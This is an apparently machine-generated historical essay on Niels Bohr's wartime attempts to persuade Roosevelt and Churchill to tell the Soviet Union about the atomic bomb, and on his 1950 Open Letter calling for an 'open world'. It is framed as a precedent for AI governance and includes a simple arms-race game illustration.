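# Niels Bohr's "open world" letter as a precedent for AI governance

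## What did Bohr ask of Roosevelt and Churchill, and how did they answer?

On 9 June 1950 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr published his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950), which called for an "open world" in which social conditions and technical enterprises, including military preparations, would be common knowledge in every country. The letter also included parts of two previously secret memoranda from 1944 and 1945, when Bohr had tried to persuade the American president, Franklin Roosevelt, and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb before anyone used it. Roosevelt and Churchill refused, and ordered enquiries into Bohr. Writers on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) have since cited the episode as a precedent, because they too ask whether rivals building a dangerous technology should tell one another what they are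 doing.

Bohr (1885–1962) published a quantum theory of the atom in 1913, and from 1921 ran an institute in Copenhagen that drew physicists from many countries. He came to politics late and preferred to work quietly. *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'* (Aaserud, 2006) gives two early cases. When the Soviet authorities stopped the physicist Peter Kapitza from returning to Cambridge in 1934, Bohr advised against a joint protest by European scientists because it might offend Moscow, and recommended a personal appeal from someone the Russians respected. Four years later another Soviet physicist, Lev Landau, disappeared, and Bohr wrote to Stalin.

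The Manhattan Project was the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, with Britain as junior partner. By late 1943 it was building plants to separate uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and reactors to make plutonium at Hanford, Washington, and was designing the weapon at a secret laboratory in Los Alamos, New Mexico. Britain's own effort was code-named Tube Alloys. In the Quebec Agreement of 19 August 1943, the two governments promised not to use the bomb against third parties without each other's consent. They also agreed not to share information about it with third parties unless both consented (International Churchill Society, 2013). They did not tell the Soviet Union, their ally against Germany, about the project. Anyone who wanted the Soviets to be told therefore had to persuade both Roosevelt and Churchill.

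Very few people in Britain knew enough to argue the point. *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans, 2009) describes how Churchill repeatedly refused to fully inform the Cabinet, the service ministers or the Chiefs of Staff. Clement Attlee, who succeeded him as prime minister in July 1945, said he had known "absolutely nothing" about the weapon.

### From Copenhagen to Los Alamos

Bohr stayed in Denmark after Germany occupied it in April 1940. Early in 1943 he turned down a secret invitation to work in Britain because he did not think anyone could build an atomic bomb before the war ended. That September the Germans moved against Denmark's Jews, and Bohr, whose mother was Jewish, escaped by boat to Sweden. Three weeks later the Royal Air Force flew him to Britain in the bomb bay of an unarmed Mosquito. His headgear was too small, and he lost consciousness on the way. The story comes from lectures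 that J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, gave in 1963 and 1964, which The New York Review of Books printed in shortened form.

In London the physicist James Chadwick told Bohr about the American plants. Bohr agreed to join the British mission to the project, and almost at once began to worry about what would follow the war. Sir John Anderson, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, who was in charge of Tube Alloys, was sympathetic. By Oppenheimer's account, Bohr had three purposes when he crossed to the United States at the end of 1943. His cover story, which was true, was that he came to discuss the future of international scientific cooperation. He also came secretly to help with the bomb and, even more secretly, to press his political case with Anderson's agreement. His first serious question at Los Alamos was whether the bomb was really big enough.

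Early in 1944 Bohr set out his ideas in a letter to Anderson, who was already trying, without success, to open a discussion inside the British government. When Anderson asked Churchill in March to let more people into the secret, Churchill wrote "What can they do about it?" in the margin, as Hymans found in the files. Anderson and Lord Halifax, the British ambassador in Washington, liked Bohr's ideas but thought it was the wrong time to back him officially. They agreed instead that he could talk to Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and close adviser to Roosevelt, whom Bohr already knew. Frankfurter had no formal clearance, and Bohr spoke only after Frankfurter had shown that he knew of the project. Frankfurter then went to Roosevelt, reported that the President was impressed, and encouraged Bohr to tell Churchill that Roosevelt wanted to discuss the postwar situation with him. Anderson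 and Halifax arranged Bohr's journey.

### The request

Bohr wanted the United States and Britain to tell the Soviet Union that the bomb project existed, before they used the weapon and preferably before they finished it. He then wanted them to open talks on international control, which at the time meant supervision of atomic materials and plants by an international body. He feared that if they kept the project secret from their ally until they used the bomb, they would destroy Soviet trust and set off an arms race.

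Bohr proposed first consulting the Russians without giving them bomb designs or other technical information. In his memorandum of March 1945, he wrote that governments need only ask what attitude each would take if the prospects of atomic physics, already common knowledge in outline, came true on a scale that called for exceptional action. CERN Courier says he urged "open sharing" of the technology with all nations, which overstates this first step. His memorandum of July 1944 does include exchange of information and openness about industry and military preparations, but as concessions that every party would make under an agreement, in return for a guarantee of common security. Oppenheimer understood the plan in the same way. Roosevelt, or someone with his authority, should talk privately to Stalin or someone with Stalin's authority, and a public explanation would come only after the two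 sides had reached some understanding.

Bohr's own papers are much less explicit than this. The passages of the July 1944 memorandum that he later published never name the Soviet Union; they mention "conflicting attitudes towards social and economic problems" among the allies. In a fuller text of his lecture, which appears in Meade's *J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2023), Oppenheimer said it was overwhelmingly clear that such phrases meant Russia. But he had talked with Bohr at length, and a head of government with only an hour to spare had less context for interpreting them.

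### Kapitza's letter and the interview with Churchill

When Bohr reached London in April 1944, he learned that the Soviet embassy was holding a letter for him from Kapitza, who now had a laboratory in Moscow. Kapitza had heard of Bohr's escape to Sweden and invited him to work among colleagues in the Soviet Union. Bohr and the British Secret Service agreed that this might be a veiled invitation to join a Soviet bomb project, and they drafted the answer together. Bohr thanked Kapitza warmly, explained his presence in Britain and America as preparation for scientific cooperation after the war, and said he could not come for now.

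The suspicion was reasonable, though it may have been unfair to Kapitza. According to Kozhevnikov (2019), the Soviet project began on a small scale in early 1943, and Kapitza took no part until 1945, although Soviet leaders had consulted him about it at the end of 1942. This does not show what the officials who let the letter through intended.

Getting an appointment with Churchill took weeks and the help of two men who knew about the bomb: Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, and Sir Henry Dale, president of the Royal Society. Dale warned Cherwell that Bohr's "mild, philosophical vagueness of expression, and his inarticulate whisper" might defeat a desperately busy prime minister. The meeting took place on 16 May, three weeks before the Normandy landings, and went as badly as Dale had feared. Churchill and Cherwell bickered, and Bohr could hardly speak. The historian Graham Farmelo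 quotes Bohr as saying afterwards that Churchill "scolded us like two schoolboys".

Six days later he tried again in a letter. Most of the *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944) describes the American plants, and it compares modern physicists to the alchemists. Bohr remarked that the work had taken less effort than anyone might have expected, which bore on "the question of an eventual competition". He also assured Churchill that he had not meant to comment on how the statesmen had arranged the joint enterprise, so Churchill may have taken him for a critic of the Quebec Agreement. He left the message from "the President's friend", as he called Frankfurter, until the end. It said that Roosevelt saw in the project "grave dangers, but also unique opportunities" and hoped to find ways of handling it together with Churchill. The letter does not mention the Soviet Union or propose telling it anything.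 Oppenheimer knew of no reply.

### Roosevelt and the note at Hyde Park

Back in the United States, Bohr wrote the July memorandum at Frankfurter's suggestion, and Roosevelt met him on 26 August 1944. Bohr left delighted. Aaserud writes that Roosevelt expressed strong appreciation of his ideas and promised to raise them with Churchill at their coming conference in Quebec. Roosevelt also told Bohr not to let Churchill's reaction discourage him, since Churchill often took a hard line at first and came round later. This detail comes from Bohr's son Aage, who was present, and the blogger johnw retells it in *Bohr Keeps Trying. It Goes Down Anyway*.

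On 7 September Bohr sent Roosevelt a letter of thanks. A Soviet physics journal later printed the English text in *On the fortieth anniversary of the victory of the Soviet people* (1985). In the letter, Bohr pointed out that several countries had begun work on atomic energy, and that the victors would presumably all get hold of German expertise after Germany's defeat. He suggested that old friendships between scientists might help to convey, "with entire regard to security", how much was at stake. Oppenheimer thought that this letter, from a man who had been invited to Moscow only that spring, might have done harm.

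After the Quebec conference, Churchill went to Roosevelt's home at Hyde Park, New York, where the two men initialled a short note, or aide-mémoire. The typed date is 18 September 1944, but John Martin, a member of Churchill's party, wrote "actually 19th" in the margin of the British copy, and 19 September is the better date. The US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the visit records that Churchill stayed until 10:30 that evening and that Roosevelt, as usual, kept no minutes of their conversations.

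In the note's first paragraph, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected "the suggestion that the world should be informed regarding tube alloys" in order to reach an international agreement on control and use. The matter was to remain under "the utmost secrecy". Once they had a bomb, they "might perhaps, after mature consideration" use it against the Japanese, with a warning that the bombardment would continue until Japan surrendered. In the second paragraph, they agreed to continue full collaboration between their countries after Japan's defeat, unless both chose to end it. In the third, they wrote that "enquiries should be made regarding the activities of Professor Bohr", with steps to ensure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

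The official American edition, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, replaces that last paragraph with a row of dots. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (1944) includes it, taken from Churchill's own copy.

Oppenheimer believed that the first paragraph rested on "a total misunderstanding". The two leaders rejected an announcement to the world, but Bohr had asked them only to speak confidentially to one ally. The order about the Russians in the third paragraph suggests that they would have rejected his actual proposal even if they had understood it.

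### Their reasons, and the defence of Bohr

The note's only argument for the refusal is the need for secrecy. In a blunter letter to Cherwell, Churchill suggested locking Bohr up, or at least warning him that he had come "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Aaserud traces the suspicion mainly to Bohr's contact with Kapitza and, to a lesser extent, to his conversation with Frankfurter.

Historians have looked for larger motives behind Churchill's refusal. Hymans thinks that Churchill fervently wanted to bind Britain and America together and had only a dim idea of how far the bomb would change the world. Martin Sherwin and Barton Bernstein, whose reading Hymans disputes in part, hold that Churchill saw the bomb's postwar value early and wanted it as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. Field Marshal Alanbrooke's diary from the Potsdam conference of July 1945 supports them. It describes an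 elated Churchill talking of being able to "just blot out Moscow". But the entry is weaker evidence for what he thought in 1944, because he said this after the first successful test. Hymans also argues persuasively that the refusal was Churchill's own more than Britain's, since Anderson, Halifax and Cherwell, the three men who worked most closely with him on the bomb, all had misgivings about using it without diplomatic preparation.

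Cherwell, who had done little to help Bohr in May, now defended him. On 22 September Roosevelt called Cherwell to the White House with Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime science. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) records that the President was "very much disturbed in regard to security" and asked how much Bohr knew, whether they trusted him, and how Frankfurter had heard of the project. Cherwell told the story of Bohr's escape. Bush described the precautions the Americans had taken before letting Bohr into the work, and suggested that Frankfurter had learned of the project from someone else. Both men stressed Bohr's contributions, including useful intelligence about Germany. His refusal of the Russian invitation also came up. The next day, in a *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush reported that he and General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, saw little danger that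 Bohr would be indiscreet. Anderson also defended Bohr.

Bush's record also shows that Bohr's ideas had reached him badly distorted. He believed they included immediate disclosure, a threat to use the bomb against Germany, and a peace maintained by joint British and American control of the weapon. The last is close to the opposite of what Bohr wanted.

Accounts differ on whether Roosevelt ever meant to help. CERN Courier describes a sympathetic president who gave way to Churchill, while Farmelo concludes that neither leader wanted anything to do with Bohr's ideas. Bush's memorandum supports Farmelo's view. According to Frankfurter, he and Roosevelt discussed the bomb early in 1944, and he left with a message for Churchill. Yet in September Roosevelt apparently said that he had professed ignorance when Frankfurter raised the subject. Roosevelt may have been protecting himself, since Churchill's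 adviser was in the room. He also spoke that day in favour of complete interchange with Britain after the war.

Other evidence suggests that Roosevelt had not made up his mind. In the same conversation, three days after he had initialled the note, he wondered aloud whether to use the bomb on the Japanese at all or only to threaten them after a full-scale test in America. In a further *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, Bush reported telling Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, on 25 September that the President seemed to have thought the matter "only part way through". That seems the fairest reading, and Bohr probably mistook a friendly hearing for a commitment.

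### Spring 1945

The enquiries came to nothing, but Bohr never reached Roosevelt again. In a second memorandum, finished on 24 March 1945, a month before the San Francisco conference that founded the United Nations, he urged an approach to the Soviet Union while it could still pass for "friendly advice". When Roosevelt died on 12 April, Halifax and Frankfurter were walking in a park across from the White House, talking about Bohr's hopes. Oppenheimer did not know whether Roosevelt had read the memorandum.

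Bush passed the memoranda to Stimson, who soon set up the Interim Committee to advise on atomic energy. Bohr wanted to see Stimson but never managed to. Part of his request came up again in June, when the committee's scientific panel, which included Oppenheimer, recommended that the government talk to its allies about the future before firmly deciding to use the bomb. The committee agreed that the talks should begin at Potsdam. There the new president, Harry Truman, walked over to Stalin without his interpreter and told him that the United States had a powerful new weapon and was thinking of using it against Japan. He did not mention international control. Oppenheimer called this "carrying casualness rather far".

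Bohr had left America in June and was waiting in England when the bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Five days later *The Times* printed an article under his name that gave the essence of his argument but didn't mention that he had put it to Roosevelt and tried to put it to Churchill. He first disclosed those approaches in print in the Open Letter.

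## What does the Open Letter of 1950 argue?

The Open Letter combines a record of Bohr's earlier memoranda with a new appeal to the United Nations, which ends the letter. After some pages on science before the war, Bohr quotes at length from the memoranda of July 1944 and March 1945, and from a third, dated 17 May 1948, which he had given to George Marshall, the American Secretary of State. Short passages of narrative connect the quotations, which take up close to half of the text. Bohr left out the scientific survey from the first memorandum and some remarks from the second that he thought had lost their interest.

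Bohr explained that he had stayed out of public debate while the United Nations might still agree on controlling atomic energy, and that he had consulted no government before publishing. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reprinted the letter that July as *For an Open World* (1950). Bohr wrote its parts over six years for different readers, so the argument shifts from part to part, though he never quite acknowledges the shift.

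### The argument of 1944 and 1945

Bohr's first premise was that no country could keep a lead in atomic weapons. He told Roosevelt that a permanent threat to everyone might outweigh any "temporary advantage, however great". His reasons were that the project had taken less effort than expected, as he had also told Churchill, and that the work kept revealing easier ways to make the materials and increase their effect. By March 1945 he expected that any nation with large industrial resources would soon be able to build such weapons.

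In the lecture that Meade edited, Oppenheimer said that Bohr also knew of the possibility of thermonuclear weapons and alluded to it discreetly. He thought Bohr had expected bomb-making to get easier faster than it did. But Bohr was right on the most important point, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Bohr had predicted that chasing a first-mover advantage would be pointless and would start an arms race. At the Open World Conference (2025), the international relations scholar Ole Wæver argued that the Cold War proved Bohr right for half a century. The Cold War is much weaker evidence that openness would have prevented the race, because neither side tried openness in the 1940s.

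If the lead cannot last, the leading country has to choose between an agreement and a race. Bohr worried most about a race that each side prepared in secret. Fear of being left behind had already led several countries to explore military uses of atomic energy secretly. He wrote that "customary measures" of control would not be enough, but did not say which measures he meant. The 1945 memorandum proposes instead universal access to scientific discoveries and international control over every major technical enterprise, industrial or military. That is a lot to ask for the sake of one weapon, but it makes sense if a government could hide a bomb plant inside an ordinary industrial complex, because inspectors who saw only the declared atomic sites would learn little.

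Bohr thought atomic weapons were unusually easy to supervise. Producing the active materials took a special kind of effort, and they would explode only under specific conditions, so controls should work as long as inspectors were guaranteed access. He proposed that a standing committee of experts, attached to an international security organisation, follow new discoveries and recommend changes to the controls. The organisation would use the committee's advice to decide when countries could use atomic energy in industry without anyone being able to assemble an explosive.

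The guarantee of common security, which was meant to make this much intrusion acceptable, is the least developed part of the argument. Bohr never says who would provide it or what would happen to a country that cheated. He writes of loyal cooperation in enforcing the controls and adds, as an inducement, that every nation would share in the industrial benefits.

Bohr argued that the side with the lead should make the first move, because governments could judge one another's sincerity only by asking what each was prepared to concede. The approach would therefore be a test as well as a proposal. Oppenheimer remembered him jokingly calling it "another experimental arrangement". In quantum physics, what an experimenter can observe depends on how the apparatus is set up, and Bohr hoped that a different diplomatic approach would bring out different Soviet behaviour.

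The move also had to come early. Once rivals had advanced their own preparations, an approach from the leader would look like coercion, which no great nation would accept. Yet in the same memorandum Bohr expected the other governments to agree once they had time to consider "the consequences of a refusal". A state that already has the bomb can hardly ask others to consider those consequences without seeming to threaten them. Bohr's solution was to raise the matter before the weapon existed, which was impossible after August 1945.

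### Openness as the first step

After the war Bohr still thought the countries that had pioneered the technology should make the first move, but he now wanted them to offer full mutual openness. He reasoned that their proposal would carry weight because they still had valuable information. He put this privately to the Acting Secretary of State on a visit to the United States in 1946. He was also unhappy with that year's American report on atomic control, which Oppenheimer had helped to write, because it proposed ending secrecy as one measure among many and Bohr wanted it to be the central one.

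In 1948 John McCloy, a former Assistant Secretary of War, arranged for Bohr to see Marshall. Aaserud considers the papers from this contact Bohr's most detailed statements of his views. In the memorandum of May 1948, Bohr argued that the United Nations talks had failed because governments distrusted one another too much to agree on controls. He therefore wanted the United States to make openness itself the issue and offer "immediate measures towards openness on a mutual basis". Each country would give the others whatever information they wanted about its conditions and developments. Marshall was about to present the American position to the UN General Assembly in Paris, and Bohr hoped he would announce there that the United States was ready to do away with secrets, but Marshall did not do so.

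The Open Letter thus reverses the order of events Bohr proposed in 1944. He had then wanted governments to negotiate atomic control, with openness as one of the concessions. The letter instead asks them to take a "decisive initial step" towards openness so that a treaty becomes possible later. It also treats security as a result of openness, whereas the 1944 memorandum had states require a guarantee before they opened up. Bohr now writes that only full mutual openness can "guarantee common security", and he leaves for later whatever international authorities might be needed.

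Bohr also argued that an offer was worth making even if Moscow refused, as some officials expected. It would do good "irrespective of the immediate response", he told Marshall, because it would show the world that one side was willing to live under the same scrutiny as everyone else. It would also encourage people fighting for human rights. Refusing would put a government in an awkward position, because it would amount to admitting a lack of confidence in its own cause.

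A Soviet reply to this last point came 35 years later. Suvorov (1985), in *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"*, introduced the first Russian translation of the letter. He praised Bohr's alarm about the bomb but called the open world unrealisable, because capitalist firms depend on industrial secrets. He thought the exchange of knowledge among socialist countries already achieved it to some extent. Then he quoted the sentence about confession and answered that the Soviet people were convinced of their cause and needed only peace. He did not explain why such a confident state could not show its military plants to inspectors. But he found an answer easily, which suggests that Bohr overestimated how embarrassing it would be to refuse, at least for a government that controls its own press. Designing an offer to shame those who reject it also makes it less like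 the friendly approach Bohr had recommended in 1945.

Bohr admitted that openness would require greater changes in countries where "new social structures are being built up in temporary seclusion", and wrote that everyone should be ready to help with the difficulties. This was a polite description of Stalin's Soviet Union, and it treats the problem as one of administrative practice. He had been franker with Marshall in 1948, when he wrote that it hardly needed spelling out what it would mean to have social conditions in every country "open for judgment and comparison". He evidently expected the comparison to favour the West, which might give an American official a reason to make the offer but would have given a Soviet official a reason to reject it.

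### How much openness, and where the idea came from

Taken literally, the letter sets almost no limits on openness. It calls for free access to information about all aspects of life in every country, and never uses the word "privacy". Oppenheimer, Bohr's friend, understood him more narrowly. In the text that Meade edited, Oppenheimer says Bohr thought the world would still need privacy, respect for individual rights and "the quiet processes of government and management", and that only what might threaten the security of the world had to be open to the world. Oppenheimer was speaking in 1964, after Bohr's death, and may have made Bohr's position sound more consistent than it was. Still, his version fits Bohr's preference for confidential talks and the 1945 memorandum, which would open "major" technical enterprises to control and does not mention private affairs.

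Scholars disagree about how far the argument grew out of Bohr's physics. His principle of complementarity holds that some properties of a quantum object, such as its wave and particle behaviour, appear only in experiments that cannot be carried out together, and that a full description must include both. Some readers find the same pattern in his view of the bomb as both a danger and an opportunity. Oppenheimer instead connected the argument to the complementarity between love and justice, which Bohr had thought about since his youth.

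Other accounts at the Open World Conference did not rely on complementarity. The physicist Tomas Bohr, Niels Bohr's grandson, traced the idea to working science, where competitors had found they progressed fastest by being open with one another. The historian Christian Joas pointed to Niels Bohr's long commitment to scientific internationalism, to early Cold War politics and to the effort to rebuild European research that led to CERN. These explanations need fewer assumptions. The letter opens with the international exchange of ideas among physicists and never mentions complementarity, and a reader can follow every step of its argument without knowing the concept.

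### A two-state illustration

A small game can illustrate which of these steps the argument depends on most, though Bohr used nothing like it. Two states each decide whether to hold back from building a weapon or race to build it. The table gives State A's payoffs, and State B faces the same choice and payoffs.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **A races** | 3 | 1 |

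Let *p* be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will hold back. If A holds back, it can expect 4*p*. If A races, it can expect 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Holding back is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ 1 + 2*p*, which means when *p* is at least one half. Two states that would both prefer peace can therefore end up racing, and get 1 each in place of 4, simply because each suspects the other. Information can rescue them. If A's inspectors tour B's factories and find nothing, *p* rises and A can safely hold back. (If they find a bomb plant, A will race, so openness helps only when the other side is in fact willing to hold back.)

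If racing alone is worth 5, because the winner can expect to dominate the loser, then racing has an expected value of 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, which is always one more than holding back. State A will race even if it is certain that B's factories are peaceful, so information alone doesn't change its decision.

A penalty of 2 on any state caught racing alone brings that payoff back to 3 and restores the first game. The penalty depends on openness, since nobody can punish a violation they don't detect. If inspectors catch a lone racer with probability *q*, holding back is worthwhile only when *p* is at least 1/(2*q*). If detection is certain, the threshold is one half, as before. It rises to two thirds if inspectors catch three violators in four, and if they catch fewer than half, holding back is never worthwhile.

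In these terms, Bohr's first premise, that a lead is temporary, means that racing alone is worth 3 rather than 5. A statesman who expected the bomb to bring lasting supremacy would have seen himself in the second game, where an offer of openness is no use without a sanction behind it. The 1944 memorandum pairs openness with a sanction and could work in either game, provided the sanction had force. The 1950 appeal relies on openness alone and works only if Bohr was right that the lead was temporary. The game makes his case look stronger in one respect, because it assumes a sanction that someone would in reality have had to impose on a great power.

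### Why Bohr did not join the appeals against the bomb

Bohr's reasoning also kept him apart from people who might have seemed natural allies. In March 1950 the World Peace Council met in Stockholm and issued the Stockholm Appeal, which called for the abolition of nuclear weapons. The council's first president was Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whom Marx Memorial Library's *The Threat of Nuclear War and the Stockholm Appeal* describes as a committed communist and respected physicist. When others urged Bohr to join the appeal, he objected strongly and insisted that any approach had to begin with a full exchange of information among nations, as Aaserud records. If governments only promised to give up the bomb, they would know no more than before about what the others were building and would have little more reason to trust one another.

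The quarrel also reached Léon Rosenfeld, a Belgian physicist and Marxist who had been Bohr's close assistant and collaborator since 1930. In *Cold War ideology and international science politics*, Jacobsen describes Rosenfeld's outbursts against Bohr's political activities as quite unlike the rest of their work together. They clashed over the open world and the Stockholm Appeal, among other subjects.

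Five years later the philosopher Bertrand Russell drafted a statement on nuclear war for eminent scientists to sign. He sent it to Bohr on 5 April 1955 with a list of suggested signatories, according to the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 55769* (1996). Eleven people, including Albert Einstein, Max Born and Joliot-Curie, signed what became the Russell–Einstein Manifesto. Its resolution, which the Nuclear Museum reproduces, urges governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war cannot further their purposes and to settle their disputes peacefully, but does not call for them to open anything to inspection.

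Aaserud explains Bohr's decision not to sign in the same way as his refusal of 1950. The use of a public declaration may also have mattered. Russell believed that scientists' detachment gave them a special authority to address the public, but Nickerson (2013), in *Taking a Stand*, shows that some of the scientists Russell approached did not think it proper to make political declarations. Bohr had published one himself, so he can hardly have objected to all of them. But after the Open Letter he went back to approaching statesmen in private, without much success.

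## Why did Bohr's proposal fail, and could it have worked?

By June 1950 the arms race Bohr had hoped to prevent was under way. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and in January 1950 President Truman had announced that the United States would develop the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. On 25 June, sixteen days after the date on the Open Letter, North Korea invaded South Korea.

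The press noticed the letter but simplified it. *Scientist Warns of Danger of Atomic Deadlock* (1950), a United Press report on page five of New Zealand's Greymouth Evening Star, said that Bohr wanted a free exchange of scientific information. It didn't mention industry or military preparations, which governments would find much harder to open. The Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1950) described his proposal more fully, noting that he wanted far more than looser rules on technical secrets, and offered copies of the letter for the cost of postage. But the front page of the same issue discussed whether to use the atomic bomb in Korea, and reported that the House of Representatives had just passed a bill making it easier to suspend government employees as security risks.

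Both superpowers had already stated their positions that spring, when the International Committee of the Red Cross appealed for a ban on atomic weapons. The State Department replied that "only the Soviet Union stands in the way of agreement", as the Federation of American Scientists reported in June. It also said that a treaty resting on good faith was worth no more than the good faith of its signatories. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Atomic Weapons Ban* (1950), the Moscow newspaper *Izvestia* backed the appeal and said that Russia had demanded a ban and strict international control before it had the bomb, and still did. Each government could therefore claim that it already favoured control and blame the other for the deadlock.

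No government took up Bohr's offer. In 1985 Suvorov claimed that the would-be monopolists of 1950 had met Bohr's ideas with "unconcealed irritation", but he quoted no such reactions. In Denmark, however, an official committee, Atomoplysningsudvalget, reprinted the letter in *Atomvaabenproblemer* (1962) to show how far events had confirmed it.

### Would a better advocate have succeeded?

The refusals of 1944 need more explanation, because the wartime alliance still held and no one had yet used the bomb. Some causes were accidental, such as Bohr's mumbling and the timing of Kapitza's letter. Bohr also came late, after the Quebec Agreement had bound Britain and America to secrecy.

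Bohr lobbied in private, so he had nobody to press his case once Roosevelt and Churchill had rejected it. After Hiroshima, scientists formed organisations and lobbied openly for international control. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, count their support among the reasons the US government took the idea seriously. But Bohr could hardly have campaigned openly in 1944 without revealing the bomb project.

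Another memorandum gives some idea of what a better advocate might have achieved. On 30 September 1944, eleven days after the Hyde Park note, Bush and the chemist James Conant, who helped him direct American war research, advised Stimson on the future of atomic energy. Both were insiders whom nobody suspected of confiding in Moscow. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, they warned that other countries could catch up within four years, that the United States could not monopolise the raw materials, and that too much secrecy could start an arms race with the Soviet Union. They proposed sharing the science with all countries, keeping only manufacturing and military details secret, with inspections by an international organisation.

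Bush and Conant's advice to Stimson was close to Bohr's, and it had no more effect on what Truman told Stalin at Potsdam ten months later. The comparison isn't exact, because Stimson could not settle the matter himself and Bohr cared most about a private talk with Stalin. Still, it suggests that a clearer speaker would have had an easier half-hour meeting with Churchill but probably would have received the same answer.

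### How long would the lead last?

Bohr's argument depended on the premise that any lead would be short. Many American officials rejected it, though the American atomic monopoly lasted only four years. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* shows that General Groves, who is often said to have expected a twenty-year monopoly, gave three different estimates in three months of 1945. In September he said seven to ten years if the Soviets worked at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives five to twenty years, depending on how hard a country tried. In November he told the Senate fifteen to twenty years, and probably twenty, if the work were done in complete secrecy.

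Some physicists who knew their Soviet colleagues made closer estimates of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. In 1945 Leo Szilard estimated six years, and in 1946 Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five. But expertise did not guarantee accuracy, since Oppenheimer wrote in 1948 that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb "for a long time to come". That September the CIA put the most likely date for a first test at mid-1953.

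Groves had better grounds for his view than the result suggests. His organisation had secretly gained control of 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, and Gordin writes that the shortage did slow the Soviet project. But Groves overlooked how much Stalin could force a ruined country to give up for the bomb. Bohr was right about how short the lead would be, but an official in 1945 could reasonably have doubted him.

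Some Americans also expected to renew the lead by inventing a better weapon. Edward Teller was already urging work on a thermonuclear bomb. The United States tested a thermonuclear device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a 400-kiloton thermonuclear device in August 1953 and a 1.6-megaton bomb, more like the American design, in November 1955. The second lead lasted nine months or three years, depending on which Soviet test one counts. Either way, it was shorter than the first, which supports Bohr's argument.

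Even a short lead in atomic weapons could seem worth having. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the United States was reducing its army and, without these weapons, could not have stopped a Soviet invasion of western Europe. Groves thought the country could safely give them up only when someone could enforce a ban on war itself.

### What Stalin knew, and what he wanted

American and British doubts explain why nobody made the offer, but not how Stalin would have answered it. Soviet espionage has become central to the argument over his likely response, and both sides can cite it.

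Soviet intelligence learned of the British and American efforts shortly after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb geographies*. By September it had the gist of the Maud Report, in which a British committee concluded that a bomb was feasible. The source was almost certainly John Cairncross, one of the Soviet agents recruited at Cambridge, according to a 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books by Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who had worked on the British and American projects. Peierls also wrote that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Soviet designers based their first bomb on that description, Holloway writes in the Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994).

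The secrecy itself helped reveal the American project. The young physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear physics, correctly inferred a secret project, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge him to start a Soviet one.

Bohr was asking Roosevelt and Churchill to reveal the existence of a bomb project that Stalin already knew about. That greatly weakens the security case against his proposal but doesn't remove it. Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, feared that the British documents were planted disinformation, and the Soviet designers later rechecked Fuchs's description for a similar reason. A confidential message from Roosevelt would have given Stalin confirmation that no spy could provide, and might have led him to put more money into the Soviet project sooner.

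Stalin knew about the American bomb project and built a bomb anyway, which is why some people doubt Bohr. But the Soviet project moved slowly until August 1945, because its scientists lacked uranium and equipment and it had no special priority. Fuchs had reported that the Americans would test a bomb in July and use it on Japan if it worked. Yet Stalin, Beria and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, did not grasp what the bomb would mean for international politics, as the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) explains in its account of Holloway's book. After Hiroshima, Stalin told Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, to ask for whatever he wanted.

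The best argument for approaching Stalin early is probably that in 1944 he had not yet committed his country's scarce resources to the bomb. But if he did not think the weapon mattered much, he had little reason to let foreign inspectors into his factories in order to eliminate it.

According to a notice of Holloway's book in Amok Dispatch, he doubts that telling Stalin about the bomb before Hiroshima would have changed Soviet policy, given Stalin's "malevolent and suspicious personality". In the American Experience interview *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, Holloway says that the Soviet leaders thought the attack was directed against them. An earlier talk might have softened that impression, but it would not have removed what Holloway sees as Stalin's main worry, that the United States would use its monopoly on the bomb to dictate the postwar settlement.

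Oppenheimer said in his lectures in The New York Review of Books that Bohr wanted to consult the Soviet government very early because he understood that an open world would be out of character for the Soviet Union. Bohr was therefore less naive about Moscow than his critics sometimes assume. He was betting that Stalin's behaviour depended partly on how others treated him. Holloway's evidence makes that look like a poor bet, but the evidence is incomplete. Holloway noted in 1994 that the most important Soviet archives were still closed, and nobody had asked Stalin whether he would accept an open world, so there is no answer from him on record.

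### The Baruch Plan

The two governments did negotiate about international control in 1946, under much worse conditions. At Moscow in December 1945, the American Secretary of State, James Byrnes, had proposed moving towards it in stages, and Stalin had agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. In March 1946 a group of American experts that included Oppenheimer produced the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. They thought inspection alone could not prevent cheating, so they wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. It would spread the plants among several countries so that no state would end up with most of them if the arrangement collapsed.

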